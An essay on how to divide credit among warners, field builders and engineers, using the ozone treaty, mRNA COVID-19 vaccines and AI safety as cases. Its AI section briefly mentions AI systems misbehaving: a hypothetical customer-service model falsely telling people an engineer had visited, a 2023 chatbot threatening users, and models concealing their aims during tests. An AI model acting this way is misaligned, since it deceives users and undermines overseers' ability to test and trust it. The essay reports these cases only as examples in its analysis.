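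Dugoua also considers whether companies had developed substitutes earlier and kept them secret until the treaty made them valuable. If so, they should have rushed to patent them in late 1987, before their competitors did, but the number of patents rose gradually. DuPont and Allied, the two most active companies, did file some influential patents within weeks of the signing, so they may have had a head start. Manufacturers had begun research on substitutes in the late 1970s but dropped it around 1981, when they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation.

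Companies may instead have been responding to consumers frightened by the ozone hole. This is less likely because patents also rose for nearly all of the six substitutes that consumers never encounter, such as those used in industrial chillers. But the hole could have affected companies in other ways, for instance by convincing them that regulation was coming with or without this treaty. The estimate also includes the effects of the 1990 and 1992 amendments and of the American law that implemented them, so it is best read as the effect of the whole series of restrictions.

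Willi and colleagues, by contrast, argue that industry could have used much of the technology before the treaty. They calculated what would have happened if the world had replaced CFCs from 1975 wherever they thought replacement was feasible. In their scenario, manufacturers remove 97% of the CFCs from sprays and half from insulating foam, and stop using one common CFC solvent. Better maintenance reduces leaks, and from 1980 an existing chemical, HCFC-22, replaces a fifth of the main refrigerant.

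The amount of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere would then have peaked about 20% lower, or 30% lower over the poles. The ozone layer would recover about 20 years sooner, and the Antarctic hole 25 years sooner. A smaller hole would still have formed, because the CFCs released before 1974 were enough to cause one.

Some of this technology did not exist in 1975. Willi and colleagues support the scenario with examples from the late 1980s, such as a cleaning fluid made from plant oils that Bell Laboratories and AT&T announced in January 1988, and recycling equipment for car air conditioners from 1989. The companies began research on the cleaning fluid because they expected the treaty, and the work took a year. This shows that engineers could find a replacement quickly once they had a reason to look, but not that anybody could have stopped using the solvent in 1975. The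 evidence is much better for sprays, since North American manufacturers had removed nearly all CFCs from them by 1978.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Dugoua agrees that companies could make large cuts cheaply by recycling CFCs and using them more carefully, and that refrigeration and air conditioning were the difficult part. Willi and colleagues leave most refrigerant in place even in their optimistic scenario. Chemists had known the candidate molecules for decades, but companies still had to test whether they were poisonous, learn to make them cheaply and redesign equipment around them. Velders and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the phase-out happened without CFC-like substitutes, through other chemicals, new products and processes, conservation, or doing without. All 14 of Dugoua's molecules belong to the remaining fifth, so her patent data cover work on the hardest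 part of the problem but not engineering such as the new cleaning fluids.

The table adds the engineers to the earlier division of credit. It shows the split if all, half or none of the treaty's benefit depended on their work. We still credit the early actions to the warning. The first figure in each cell uses the low estimates and the second uses the high ones.

| How much of the treaty's benefit needed new engineering | Warning and early actions | Treaty | Engineers |
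|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% or 87% | 29% or 13% | 0% |
| Half | 66% or 85% | 24% or 11% | 10% or 4% |
| All | 61% or 83% | 19% or 9% | 19% or 9% |

In this division, the engineers never get more credit than the treaty, because they are assumed to achieve nothing without it. Dugoua's results make that assumption reasonable for new refrigerants, since companies had abandoned the research before governments acted. A complete ban is hard to imagine without any new engineering, but a 50% cut probably needed little, so the middle row is the most plausible for the period up to 2010.

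The engineers were hard to replace as a group, but no single company was. After 1987, 566 companies patented work on the substitutes, 87% of them for the first time. If DuPont had stayed out, Allied, Dow and others would have continued with the same molecules, so DuPont's but-for credit is at most for preventing a delay. A full account of the engineers' contribution would also subtract the warming caused by hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators. HFCs don't damage ozone, but governments agreed to restrict them in 2016 because they warm the planet.

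Several people who produced this evidence took part in the events or worked for organisations that did. Velders's co-authors included Stephen Andersen of the EPA and Mack McFarland of DuPont, which made about half of the CFCs sold in the United States. Both also worked with Willi on the 2021 study, after McFarland had retired and Andersen had moved to an environmental institute. That study takes much of its timeline of substitutes from histories that Andersen co-wrote, and it appeared in a journal issue in memory of Molina. Participants know things that outsiders would miss, such as how quickly a factory could change its solvent, but they may also overrate agreements that their own organisations made. The estimate that 80% of the phase-out needed no CFC-like substitutes is more credible for having a co-author from DuPont, which sold those substitutes. The claim that industry could have moved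 in 1975 deserves an independent check, ideally against the companies' own cost estimates from the time.

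## COVID-19 vaccines: preparedness, basic research and emergency production

Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs before most of the search for substitutes took place. Scientists did much of the engineering for the COVID-19 vaccines before anybody knew of the virus, and many of them were trying to treat cancer or prevent HIV. Warnings about pandemics were therefore only one of several reasons companies could make a vaccine so quickly in 2020.

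### The contributors

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries the instructions a cell follows to make a protein. The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines deliver mRNA for the spike, the protein the coronavirus uses to enter cells. The recipient's cells make spikes for a short time, and the immune system learns to attack them. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) identifies four inventions these vaccines required: a way to get mRNA into cells, a way to stop it from causing inflammation, the right shape for the spike, and a method for turning all this into a vaccine for people.

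| Contributors | What they did | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness advocates | Warned before 2020 that a pandemic was likely and that governments were not ready | Problem framing |
| Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) | Raised money from 2017 for vaccines against epidemic diseases | Field building |
| Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman | Showed in 2005 that chemically modified mRNA causes much less inflammation | Engineering |
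| Pieter Cullis's laboratory and several companies in British Columbia | Developed lipid nanoparticles, the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells | Engineering |
| Barney Graham, Jason McLellan, Kizzmekia Corbett and colleagues | Found how to hold the spike in the shape it has before it enters a cell | Engineering |
| BioNTech, Pfizer and Moderna | Combined the parts, tested the vaccines and manufactured them | Engineering |
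| Operation Warp Speed, a US government programme | Paid for trials, factories and doses before anybody knew which vaccines would work | Engineering |

Basic research doesn't clearly belong to any of the three kinds of work. The table counts it as engineering because it produced parts of the remedy, which puts five of the seven contributors in one group. If an evaluator used the Owen value and treated each kind of work as necessary, the advocates would get as much credit as those five together.

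CEPI grew out of the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, when health officials had no approved vaccine, although researchers had worked on candidates for years. Governments and foundations gave it about $460 million at its launch. It paid for work on a vaccine against Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a disease caused by a related coronavirus, and in early 2020 it paid Moderna to make the first batch of its COVID-19 vaccine for human trials.

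BioNTech and Moderna had also done years of work that prepared them to make a COVID-19 vaccine. Okuyama (2022), in *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, compared their research histories with that of a Japanese company that failed to produce an mRNA vaccine quickly. He attributes the difference partly to the two companies' long experience with the technology and with trials against other diseases. He also credits government support, and a comparison with only one unsuccessful company can't separate the two causes.

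### Could the vaccines have done without them?

A vaccine from the German company CureVac comes close to being a test of Karikó and Weissman's contribution. Like the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines, it used lipid nanoparticles and a stabilised spike, but its mRNA was unmodified. Its dose was also lower, at 12 micrograms compared with 30 for Pfizer-BioNTech and 100 for Moderna. It prevented about 48% of cases in its main trial, while the other two prevented about 95% in theirs.

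In *Discoveries concerning nucleoside base modifications*, the Nobel committee's account of the science, Karlsson Hedestam and Sandberg (2023) take CureVac's result as support for the view that modified mRNA was critical because it allowed doses high enough to protect people. They also point out that CureVac ran its trial later, when variants that antibodies neutralise less well were spreading. The gap between 48% and 95% efficacy therefore probably overstates what the modification achieved.

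It also compares mRNA vaccines only with each other. Without Karikó and Weissman, countries would still have had other types of vaccine, including the Oxford–AstraZeneca one, which arrived just as early. A scientist quoted by Medical Xpress (2023) said in October 2023 that without mRNA vaccines the world would only then have been emerging from the worst of the pandemic. That implied delay of well over a year seems long, given how many people received other vaccines in 2021, but those vaccines would have been scarcer if every country had competed for them.

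The long gap between discovery and use makes Karikó and Weissman look more replaceable. Nobody needed a COVID-19 vaccine until 2020, so a rival could have made the same discovery several years after 2005 and still been in time. In 2004, another laboratory had reported a similar finding about how immune cells recognise RNA. But the 2005 paper attracted little attention, so few others were probably working toward the same result. A later discovery would also have given BioNTech and Moderna less time to learn how to use it. If it had come in 2012, they might have started the pandemic with a technology they had barely tested in people.

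The stabilised spike design went into more vaccines than modified mRNA did. Karlsson Hedestam and Sandberg list four that used it, from Pfizer-BioNTech, Moderna, Janssen and Novavax. The design came from work that began with a failed vaccine against another respiratory virus, RSV, in 1966. In 2013 researchers identified the shape of an RSV protein before it fuses with a cell, and saw that this was the better target for a vaccine. They found the corresponding shape in a human coronavirus in 2016 and stabilised it in the MERS virus. But the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine used an ordinary spike and was still effective. The stabilised design probably improved on what the world would otherwise have had, and its but-for credit is the value of that improvement across the four vaccines.

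### Prizes, patents and the people they leave out

The Nobel Assembly (2023) gave its prize in medicine to Karikó and Weissman for "discoveries concerning nucleoside base modifications". This wording excludes the people who developed the nanoparticles and designed the vaccines' spike protein, although the rules would have allowed a third winner. The committee could argue that a prize for a discovery needs a definite discovery. Nanoparticles improved through many smaller steps, which makes it harder to single out one person.

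Even the committee's own history leaves people out. Karlsson Hedestam and Sandberg credit Cullis with a type of lipid that carries a charge only in acidic conditions, which made the particles less toxic. They also describe the T-connector, a mixing device that produces dense, uniform particles, but credit nobody for it in the text. It came from the Canadian company Protiva, where Ian MacLachlan led the research.

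Some people claim too much credit because they were first at one step. Robert Malone was the first author of a 1989 paper that used fatty particles to get mRNA into cells in a dish, and he has called himself the inventor of mRNA vaccines. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, concluded that he contributed to them but did not invent them. The lipids used in that experiment caused side effects in animals, so other researchers had to develop better ones.

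Patent disputes extend credit to some contributors whom the Nobel prize left out, but the money goes to whoever owns the patent. WBUR's *Moderna settles patent lawsuits over COVID vaccine for $950 million* (2026) reports that Moderna agreed in March 2026 to pay that sum to Arbutus and Genevant, which held the nanoparticle patents. Moderna had earlier maintained that its nanoparticles were an improved type that Arbutus's patents did not cover, and the settlement doesn't establish whether it was right.

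Moderna may owe another $1.3 billion, depending on how courts apply a law from the First World War. The law protects some government contractors from patent claims, and Moderna says it covers the doses it sold to the United States. A lower court rejected most of this defence, according to Bloomberg's *Moderna Vaccine Patent Deal Sets Up High-Stakes Immunity Appeal* (2026). Law360's *In Moderna Row, Fed. Circ. Mulls What's 'For The Government'* reports that when the appeal court heard the case in November 2026, one judge repeatedly asked why the vaccine was not "for the government". The payment could therefore more than double or stay the same, regardless of who invented what or how much the nanoparticles contributed.

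Other companies also want a share. The drugmaker GSK settled its claims against Moderna in November 2026 (Claims Journal, *GSK, Moderna Settle Patent Dispute Over Moderna COVID, RSV Shots*, 2026). Sanofi sued both Pfizer and Moderna in July of that year (Law360, *Sanofi Says Pfizer, Moderna COVID Jabs Infringe MRNA Tech*). A BioNTech subsidiary is suing Moderna, which has accused it of trying to "take credit" for Moderna's innovations (Law360, *Moderna Hits CureVac With Countersuit In COVID Vax Fight*). Each owner of an essential patent can argue that there would have been no vaccine without its invention. As with but-for credit, these claims can total far more than the vaccine is worth. The owners have shown some restraint, since none has asked a court to stop sales (BioInsights, *A return to normalcy*).

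Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) disagreed about who invented the vaccine's mRNA sequence. Moderna's patent application for the sequence, which dates back to early 2020, named only its own scientists, and in a July 2021 filing the company stated that NIH's scientists were not co-inventors. NIH wanted the application to include Corbett, Graham and their colleague John Mascola. According to CBS News' *Moderna offers NIH co-ownership of COVID vaccine patent amid dispute with government*, Moderna said its scientists had chosen the sequence without NIH's help. Its chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, had said in 2020 that the two teams "independently came to exactly the same antigen", meaning the same form of the spike. The campaign group Public Citizen cites Graham's recollection that in January 2020 Bancel was waiting for NIH to send the sequence. Morten (2023), in *The NIH-Moderna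 Vaccine*, quotes a message in which Bancel told Graham that Moderna would be "ready to run when you give us a sequence".

Part of the disagreement was over what counted as the invention, as in Kuhn's question about who discovered oxygen. NIH claimed credit for the protein, and Moderna for the mRNA that encodes it. Many different mRNA sequences can encode the same protein, so Moderna's scientists could have written the mRNA by themselves even if NIH had designed the protein.

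Bancel's claim of independence is weaker. Even if both teams chose the same spike separately in January 2020, they were using a method that NIH and university researchers had already developed. Morten says Moderna had never worked on a coronavirus vaccine before 2020, but Karlsson Hedestam and Sandberg describe a MERS project that Moderna and Graham's team began together around 2017. If they are right, Moderna had more relevant experience than Morten says, but gained it with NIH.

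In December 2021 Moderna set the application aside. Moderna's *Statement on Intellectual Property* (2021) thanked NIH for its "substantial contributions" but maintained that Moderna's scientists had invented the mRNA sequence. A year later the company agreed to license the spike technique, which NIH had developed with Dartmouth and the Scripps Research Institute, and paid $400 million. Becker's Hospital Review's *Moderna pays NIH $400M in COVID-19 vaccine licensing fees* notes that at least seven other drugmakers had already paid to use the technique. The nanoparticle companies got more than twice as much from Moderna, but the amounts reflect the strength of each side's legal case and how much it could lose at trial, not how much nanoparticles and the spike design each contributed.

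Morten argues that Moderna invented none of the vaccine's three main features and that the government did at least as much as the company to combine them. He is a critic of Moderna's prices and was partly arguing that the public should have got more for its money. He accepts that Moderna developed the process for manufacturing the vaccine on a commercial scale, which may have been the hardest part to replace in 2020, when only one other company managed to make an mRNA vaccine that worked as well.

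None of these disputes involved the preparedness advocates or CEPI, since nobody can patent a warning or a decision to fund research.

### What public money bought

Lalani and colleagues added up what the US government spent on the mRNA vaccines. They identified 205 researchers behind the key inventions, traced their papers to 2,676 NIH grants, and had two people judge each grant's relevance. They counted 34 grants as directly related. They then added contracts from the Department of Defense and from BARDA, the agency that develops medicines for public health emergencies.

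| US spending, in 2022 dollars | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development, 1985–2019 | $337 million | 1.1% |
| Clinical trials, January 2020 to March 2022 | $2.26 billion | 7.1% |
| Manufacturing capacity and basic research, same period | $108 million | 0.3% |
| Buying vaccines, same period | $29.2 billion | 91.5% |
| Total | $31.9 billion | 100% |

The shares in this table depend on vaccine prices, so the figure of about 1% for the 35 years of research before the pandemic doesn't measure how much credit that research deserves. The government paid Moderna $15.25 a dose for its first order and $26.36 in 2022. If Moderna had charged the higher price from the start, the share for buying vaccines would have been larger, even though the same doses would have protected the same people.

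The shares also depend on which research counts. Lalani and colleagues found another $5.9 billion in NIH grants that were indirectly related. If we count all of this as pre-pandemic research, the share for such research rises from 1% to 16%. Their figures exclude research spending by private companies, which rarely disclose it, and by other governments. Canada paid for much of the work on nanoparticles, and Germany gave BioNTech $445 million during the pandemic.

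Assigning credit for this money requires estimating what would have happened without it. Much of the $29.2 billion bought existing vaccines, including a billion doses for other countries. That spending helped get people vaccinated but did not make the first dose available sooner, though some earlier contracts probably did. Morten reports that in August 2020 the government agreed to pay Moderna $1.5 billion for 100 million doses, apparently even if regulators never approved the vaccine. This allowed Moderna to expand production before it had the trial results. Morten also quotes Moncef Slaoui, the head of Operation Warp Speed, as saying, "We held Moderna by the hand on a daily basis."

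Pfizer and BioNTech won approval slightly earlier than Moderna without US money for development, though they had an American order for doses and a German grant. The date of the first approval may therefore have depended little on Operation Warp Speed. There is a stronger case for crediting the programme with the speed of Moderna's trials and the number of doses available in early 2021.

### Work that happens at the same time

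It is hard to credit the early research and the emergency spending separately because a vaccine needs several things at once. In a hypothetical example, it needs only a design and a factory, and nobody can be vaccinated until both are ready. Researchers started work on the design before the outbreak, and a government subsidised the factory after it.

| Who does their part | Design ready | Factory ready | Vaccine available | Time saved |
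|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Month 17 | Month 19 | Month 19 | 0 |
| Early researchers only | Month 11 | Month 19 | Month 19 | 0 |
| Government only | Month 17 | Month 11 | Month 17 | 2 months |
| Both | Month 11 | Month 11 | Month 11 | 8 months |

Without the early researchers, the design would not have been ready until month 17, so their but-for credit is 6 months. Without the subsidies, the factory would not have been ready until month 19, so the government's but-for credit is 8 months. These credits add up to 14 months, but the researchers and the government together saved only 8. The sum counts the 6 months that required both of them twice.

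The Shapley value averages each party's contribution over the two possible orders. The early researchers save nothing if counted first, because the finished design has to wait for the factory, and 6 months if counted second, for an average of 3 months. The government saves 2 months if counted first and 8 if counted second, for an average of 5 months.

The researchers brought the design forward by 6 months and the government brought the factory forward by 8. Dividing the credit in proportion, 3.4 months to 4.6, ignores the 2 months that the government would have saved on its own.

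The result depends on how long the design would have taken without the early research. Real vaccine design drew on decades of work, and without it a design might have taken much longer than 17 months. Suppose it would have taken 27. The early research and the government subsidy would then save 16 months together. The early researchers' but-for credit rises to 16 months and their Shapley share to 12. The government's but-for credit is still 8 months, but its Shapley share falls from 5 to 4, because a subsidised factory would now save no time without the early research.

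In 2020 NIH's team designed the spike within 48 hours of the release of the virus's genome, according to an account that Morten cites, and regulators authorised the first vaccines about eleven months later. The design was quick because researchers had already solved most of the problem for MERS and RSV. Anyone who studied only those eleven months would miss that earlier work and conclude that trials and production determined the date of authorisation and that design hardly mattered.

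### Did better-prepared countries do better?

Preparedness advocates wanted vaccines, but they also asked governments to build up laboratories, surveillance and public health services. The pandemic let researchers test whether countries with more of these had fewer deaths. Researchers usually measure preparedness with the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries in October 2019 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, among other things, and ranked the United States first and Britain second.

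Most early tests of the Global Health Security Index found that its scores did not predict how well countries fared against COVID-19. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found no correlation between a country's score and how quickly it detected the virus or how many of its people died. They also found none for scores from the Joint External Evaluations, which the World Health Organization organises. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* notes that most published tests reached similar conclusions, and that several found more deaths in countries with higher scores. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries and adjusted for differences such as the age of the population. They found no meaningful link between preparedness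 scores and infection or fatality rates, but countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections.

Later work is more favourable to the index. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger countries of the European Union and Britain over time. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (−0.55). The early result may partly reflect where the virus arrived first. But the correlation became favourable in the same months that vaccines arrived, so the later result may mainly reflect faster vaccination in countries with high scores. These countries also tend to be richer.

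Better-prepared countries also count their dead more completely. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) estimates that a 10% higher preparedness score is associated with a 10.6% higher rate of recording deaths. Suppose two countries each lose 1,000 people per million, and the less prepared one records 500 of them. If the other country's score is 10% higher, it would record about 553 and wrongly appear to have done worse. This bias helps explain the early results, but it can't easily explain those of Bollyky and colleagues, who used estimates of infections and deaths that allow for under-reporting.

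*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* compares deaths from 2020 to 2024 with the 2021 edition of the index and treats the scores as a stable, pre-existing characteristic. But the compilers of that edition and the governments they scored had already seen more than a year of the pandemic, so its scores are weaker evidence about preparations made before it.

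On balance, the scores did not predict which countries would control the virus before vaccines arrived. This is evidence that the index measured readiness poorly and that laboratories and plans are not enough, but it is weaker evidence that preparedness itself was useless. A high score can't show what a government will do with its resources. The United States had the highest score, but *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts* recounts that its government began by dismissing the threat.

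Comparing countries also misses benefits that cross borders. If American and German preparations led to a vaccine that Brazil and Kenya could use, the countries with low scores benefited as well, which makes preparedness look less effective in the comparison. Comparisons of countries' spending on the year 2000 bug had the same flaw.

### What the advocates can claim

The advocates' strongest claim to credit is for the vaccine research that governments and foundations funded because they feared an epidemic. About 65% of the $337 million that Lalani and colleagues counted came from BARDA and the Department of Defense, whose programmes aimed to protect civilians and soldiers from infectious diseases. A defence research programme begun in 2011 supported both CureVac and Moderna. CEPI's founders were also responding to warnings about future epidemics.

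But this doesn't show how much of the money the advocates were responsible for. BARDA's $148 million went to Moderna's Zika vaccine in 2016, when the virus was already spreading, so officials may have been reacting to that outbreak. Others did essential work for different reasons. Weissman wanted an HIV vaccine, and BioNTech's founders wanted to treat cancer. If, in the invented example, cancer and HIV research would have had the design ready by month 14 without any warnings about pandemics, the advocates' but-for credit would be 3 months, not the full 6 that the early work saved.

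The advocates can't claim credit for better testing in countries that ignored their advice. In February 2020 many of the test kits that the US government sent to public health laboratories didn't work, and for weeks officials couldn't tell how far the virus had spread. That failure makes the advocates less persuasive to a funder who wants to know whether they can change how governments behave, but it doesn't reduce the credit they deserve for the vaccine research. They also deserve praise for foresight if they warned specifically about testing, on good evidence, and were ignored.

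The two kinds of preparation also made each other more valuable. A vaccine saves more lives if fewer people have already caught the virus, and slowing the virus does more good if a vaccine is coming. South Korea changed its rules for approving tests after a MERS outbreak in 2015. It tested widely from early 2020, and most of its people were still uninfected when they were vaccinated. In countries that followed only the advice on vaccines, vaccine research gets less but-for credit, because other people's failures reduced the number of deaths it averted.

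Preparedness is also meant to help in the next pandemic, so the credit it deserves depends partly on how long the gains last. In August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Lalani and colleagues found that the government had spent less than that directly on the technology in the 35 years before the pandemic, although late-stage development costs much more than early research. BioSpace's *Moderna Notches Much-Needed Win in COVID-19 Patent Spat With Roivant* reports that in February 2026 the US drug regulator initially refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine because of its trial design.

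These decisions don't change how many deaths vaccines averted in 2021, and the published science will remain available, but trained teams and spare factories are easier to lose. If the yearly chance of another pandemic is 3%, a capability that lasts 30 years has about a 60% chance of being needed, and one that lasts 10 years has about a 26% chance. An evaluator who credited the advocates in 2022 with protection for the next 30 years should now lower that estimate, at least for capacity that depends on American funding.

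## AI safety: credit while the outcome is open

Researchers who study ozone and vaccines know what happened and only have to estimate what would have happened otherwise. In AI safety, nobody knows what will happen or what would have happened otherwise. The field's founders warned that machines more capable than people might pursue goals nobody intended, and that people might be unable to stop them. That danger has not passed, so there is no final reduction in risk to divide credit for, and the field's work might even turn out to have increased the risk.

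### Dividing intermediate results

An evaluator can still divide credit for the results so far. These include a research field that barely existed in 2010, safety teams at several leading AI companies, widespread public concern, and an accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. These promises create no legally binding rules, as *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

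The accord uses the term "Super Intelligence", which recalls the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but as with Stigler's law, a name is weak evidence of who brought something about.

An evaluator can divide credit for the accord before knowing how it affects the risk. Suppose a warner, a field builder and the companies' executives each account for a third of the audits. If the audits lower the chance of a catastrophe by three percentage points, each gets credit for one point. Each gets minus one if the audits raise the chance by three points by giving false reassurance. This shortcut assumes the risk changes in proportion to the number of audits. If ten audits achieve nothing and the eleventh prevents a catastrophe, whoever made the eleventh possible deserves far more credit than a one-third share of the audits would suggest.

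Intermediate results also mislead when the same activity can help or harm. If a course trains twenty safety researchers and five of them later make AI more capable, a teacher judged by the number of graduates still gets full credit for all twenty.

### Who did what

| Kind of work | Contribution | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Problem framing | Yudkowsky's writing on machines whose goals conflict with ours | From 2001 |
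| Problem framing | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | 2014 |
| Field building | The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2000 |
| Field building | Grants from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder | From 2015 |
| Field building | MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors | From 2021 |
| Engineering | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the answers people prefer | First major paper 2017, ChatGPT 2022 |
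| Engineering | Interpretability, the study of how a model produces its output | From the mid-2010s |
| Engineering | Testing models for dangerous abilities, by the group now called METR and by government institutes | From 2022 |

The idea that intelligent machines could be dangerous predates Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about the need to keep an "ultraintelligent machine" under control, and *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* showed machines turning on people. But the films gave researchers little to work on. Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued that a machine might do great harm while pursuing an apparently innocent goal, and so gave researchers a question to study, which was how to specify goals safely.

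Some people did all three kinds of work. Paul Christiano was a lead author on the 2017 RLHF paper. He also persuaded many in the field to expect AI's abilities to rise gradually instead of jumping suddenly, and in 2021 he founded the organisation that METR grew out of. The Owen value requires each contributor to belong to a single group, so an evaluator who groups people by kind of work would have to count Christiano as three contributors.

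### Three histories without the early advocates

To estimate what the early advocates contributed, we have to imagine the last two decades without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or anyone who directly took their place. This measures the value of the role they filled rather than their personal but-for credit.

| History | AI around 2025 | Attention to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | About three years behind, but catching up by 2028 | Almost none until very late |
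| Similar | 6 to 12 months behind | Somewhat less |
| Unchanged | About the same | About the same, because companies and governments act anyway |

The quiet history comes from a scenario published in October 2025. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist, and Google, Microsoft and some Chinese companies develop language models as a dull business product. In 2025 the best models are roughly as capable as ChatGPT was in 2022. One company's customer service system learns to close complaints by falsely telling people that an engineer has already visited. Companies respond to such failures by buying monitoring software, and nobody asks what a more capable system might do. Chips keep improving, so when companies discover that larger models work better, they can build them quickly. By 2028 AI is about as advanced as it would have been if the three labs had existed, and almost nobody has studied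 how to control it.

The author says this is a story, not evidence. The story also includes a change that has nothing to do with safety advocates. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for advanced chip-making machines, licenses its technology to other firms, so chips become plentiful just when companies want them. A but-for estimate should leave that change out. Without the extra chips, AI would catch up more slowly, and people would have longer to notice the danger.

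The similar history comes from a reply to that scenario, which assumes that plenty of people would have pursued AI anyway. Philosophy students already discussed thinking machines, a computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and writers such as Ray Kurzweil were predicting when computers would overtake people. Yudkowsky introduced founders to investors, but on this view others would have made similar introductions a little later. The scenario's author objected that this view treats technology as predetermined. Solar power, for example, was neglected for much of the 1970s and 1980s, although people knew how to make it work.

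Sceptics within effective altruism hold that even attention to safety would have been much the same without the movement. In their view, companies would have paid for research on reliability and explainability because they want reliable products and customers dislike systems that nobody can explain. Governments worried about deepfakes and lost jobs would have started to regulate without any theory of superintelligence. Defenders answer that the movement trained researchers and staffed testing organisations, and that doing this earlier has value even if it would have happened eventually. They are claiming speed-up credit, which requires an estimate of how much later this would have happened without the movement.

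### Testing the histories

The founders' statements are evidence against the unchanged history. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) points to a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate about AI risk between Yudkowsky, Dario Amodei and others, when Amodei did not work in technology. By July 2017 Amodei worked at OpenAI, and he told a podcast that he worked mainly on safety and hoped rival organisations would cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avert an arms race. In 2021 he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic.

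Alexander uses this history to rebut the theory that AI companies invented the danger to promote their products. The rebuttal is strong because Amodei's concern came first. The history is weaker evidence that the early advocates caused his concern. He might have reached the same view alone, although it is hard to imagine a company like Anthropic without a community that already took the danger seriously.

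This history also supports the claim that the advocates sped up AI. Shane Legg gave talks about the danger before he co-founded DeepMind, and Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, whose fund became an early investor. In 2015 Sam Altman proposed what became OpenAI to Elon Musk, arguing that nobody could stop AI and that someone other than Google should build it first.

A rough count of citations to recent interpretability papers puts Anthropic and Google DeepMind ahead, OpenAI next and other companies far behind. This fits the view that founders' concern about AI matters, since if commercial pressure were enough to produce safety research, companies with worried founders would do about as much of it as the rest. But the three leading companies also have more money and researchers than most. A founder's early concern also doesn't guarantee careful practice. Musk was warning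 about AI by 2014, but xAI, which he founded in 2023, has a much weaker reputation for safety than Anthropic.

A better test is how one company behaved before and after some of its staff pressed for change. Someone who worked in communications and policy at DeepMind from 2018 recalls that the company told researchers to dismiss questions about human extinction as alarmism inspired by science fiction. Staff who took the danger seriously needed months to change this policy. Middle managers resisted them, at a company Legg had co-founded. This suggests that a company without such concerned staff would have stayed quiet for longer, though the same person also says that attitudes improved as the topic became respectable everywhere.

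Public concern is easier to explain without the advocates. In a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues that Alexander cites, more than half of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field, began campaigning in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Capable AI may therefore alarm people by itself, as the ozone hole did. But Hinton and Bengio could draw on two decades of arguments about why capable AI might be dangerous, and might have reached their conclusions later without them.

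The sceptics are most persuasive about work that customers pay for. When Microsoft released a chatbot in early 2023 that threatened and insulted users, it had to fix the problem within days, and any company would have done the same. Customers would not notice if a model concealed its aims during a test, so companies have much less reason to study that. The early advocates probably deserve more credit for research on hidden dangers than for making chatbots polite.

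### Did safety work speed up AI?

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, argued in a series of 2026 retrospectives that the field did the opposite of what it set out to do. Its plan was to advance alignment (methods for making AI do what people intend) faster than capabilities (what AI can do). In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) argues that researchers at the three leading companies used alignment as a reason to build more capable systems.

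At OpenAI, Christiano, Amodei and others first used RLHF to teach simple behaviours in toy environments. They then wanted language models strong enough to discuss human values, and Amodei used this aim to help justify scaling up GPT-2 and later GPT-3. In 2021 OpenAI was developing WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. One of its leaders presented this as alignment work, arguing that a model that can look things up might be more honest. A researcher from that period described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

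DeepMind had paid little attention to language models until Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI's safety team in 2019. Irving helped start DeepMind's first large language model, then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." In its first paper, Anthropic described a general-purpose assistant as a laboratory for alignment research. That assistant was a forerunner of Claude, Anthropic's commercial product.

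Each group could tell itself that someone else would build a chatbot if it did not. Ngo replies that this "someone else" was most likely another group worried about safety. If any one of the three groups could have started a commercial race alone, their case resembles Sempere's example of ten people who publish the same dangerous model. Each group's but-for effect is zero, because the race would have started without it, but the Shapley value assigns each group a third of the risk that the race added.

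Funders can make the same mistake. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, 3% of the $1 billion that donors had pledged. The donors reportedly gave only about $133 million in the end, so the grant was more than a fifth of the total.

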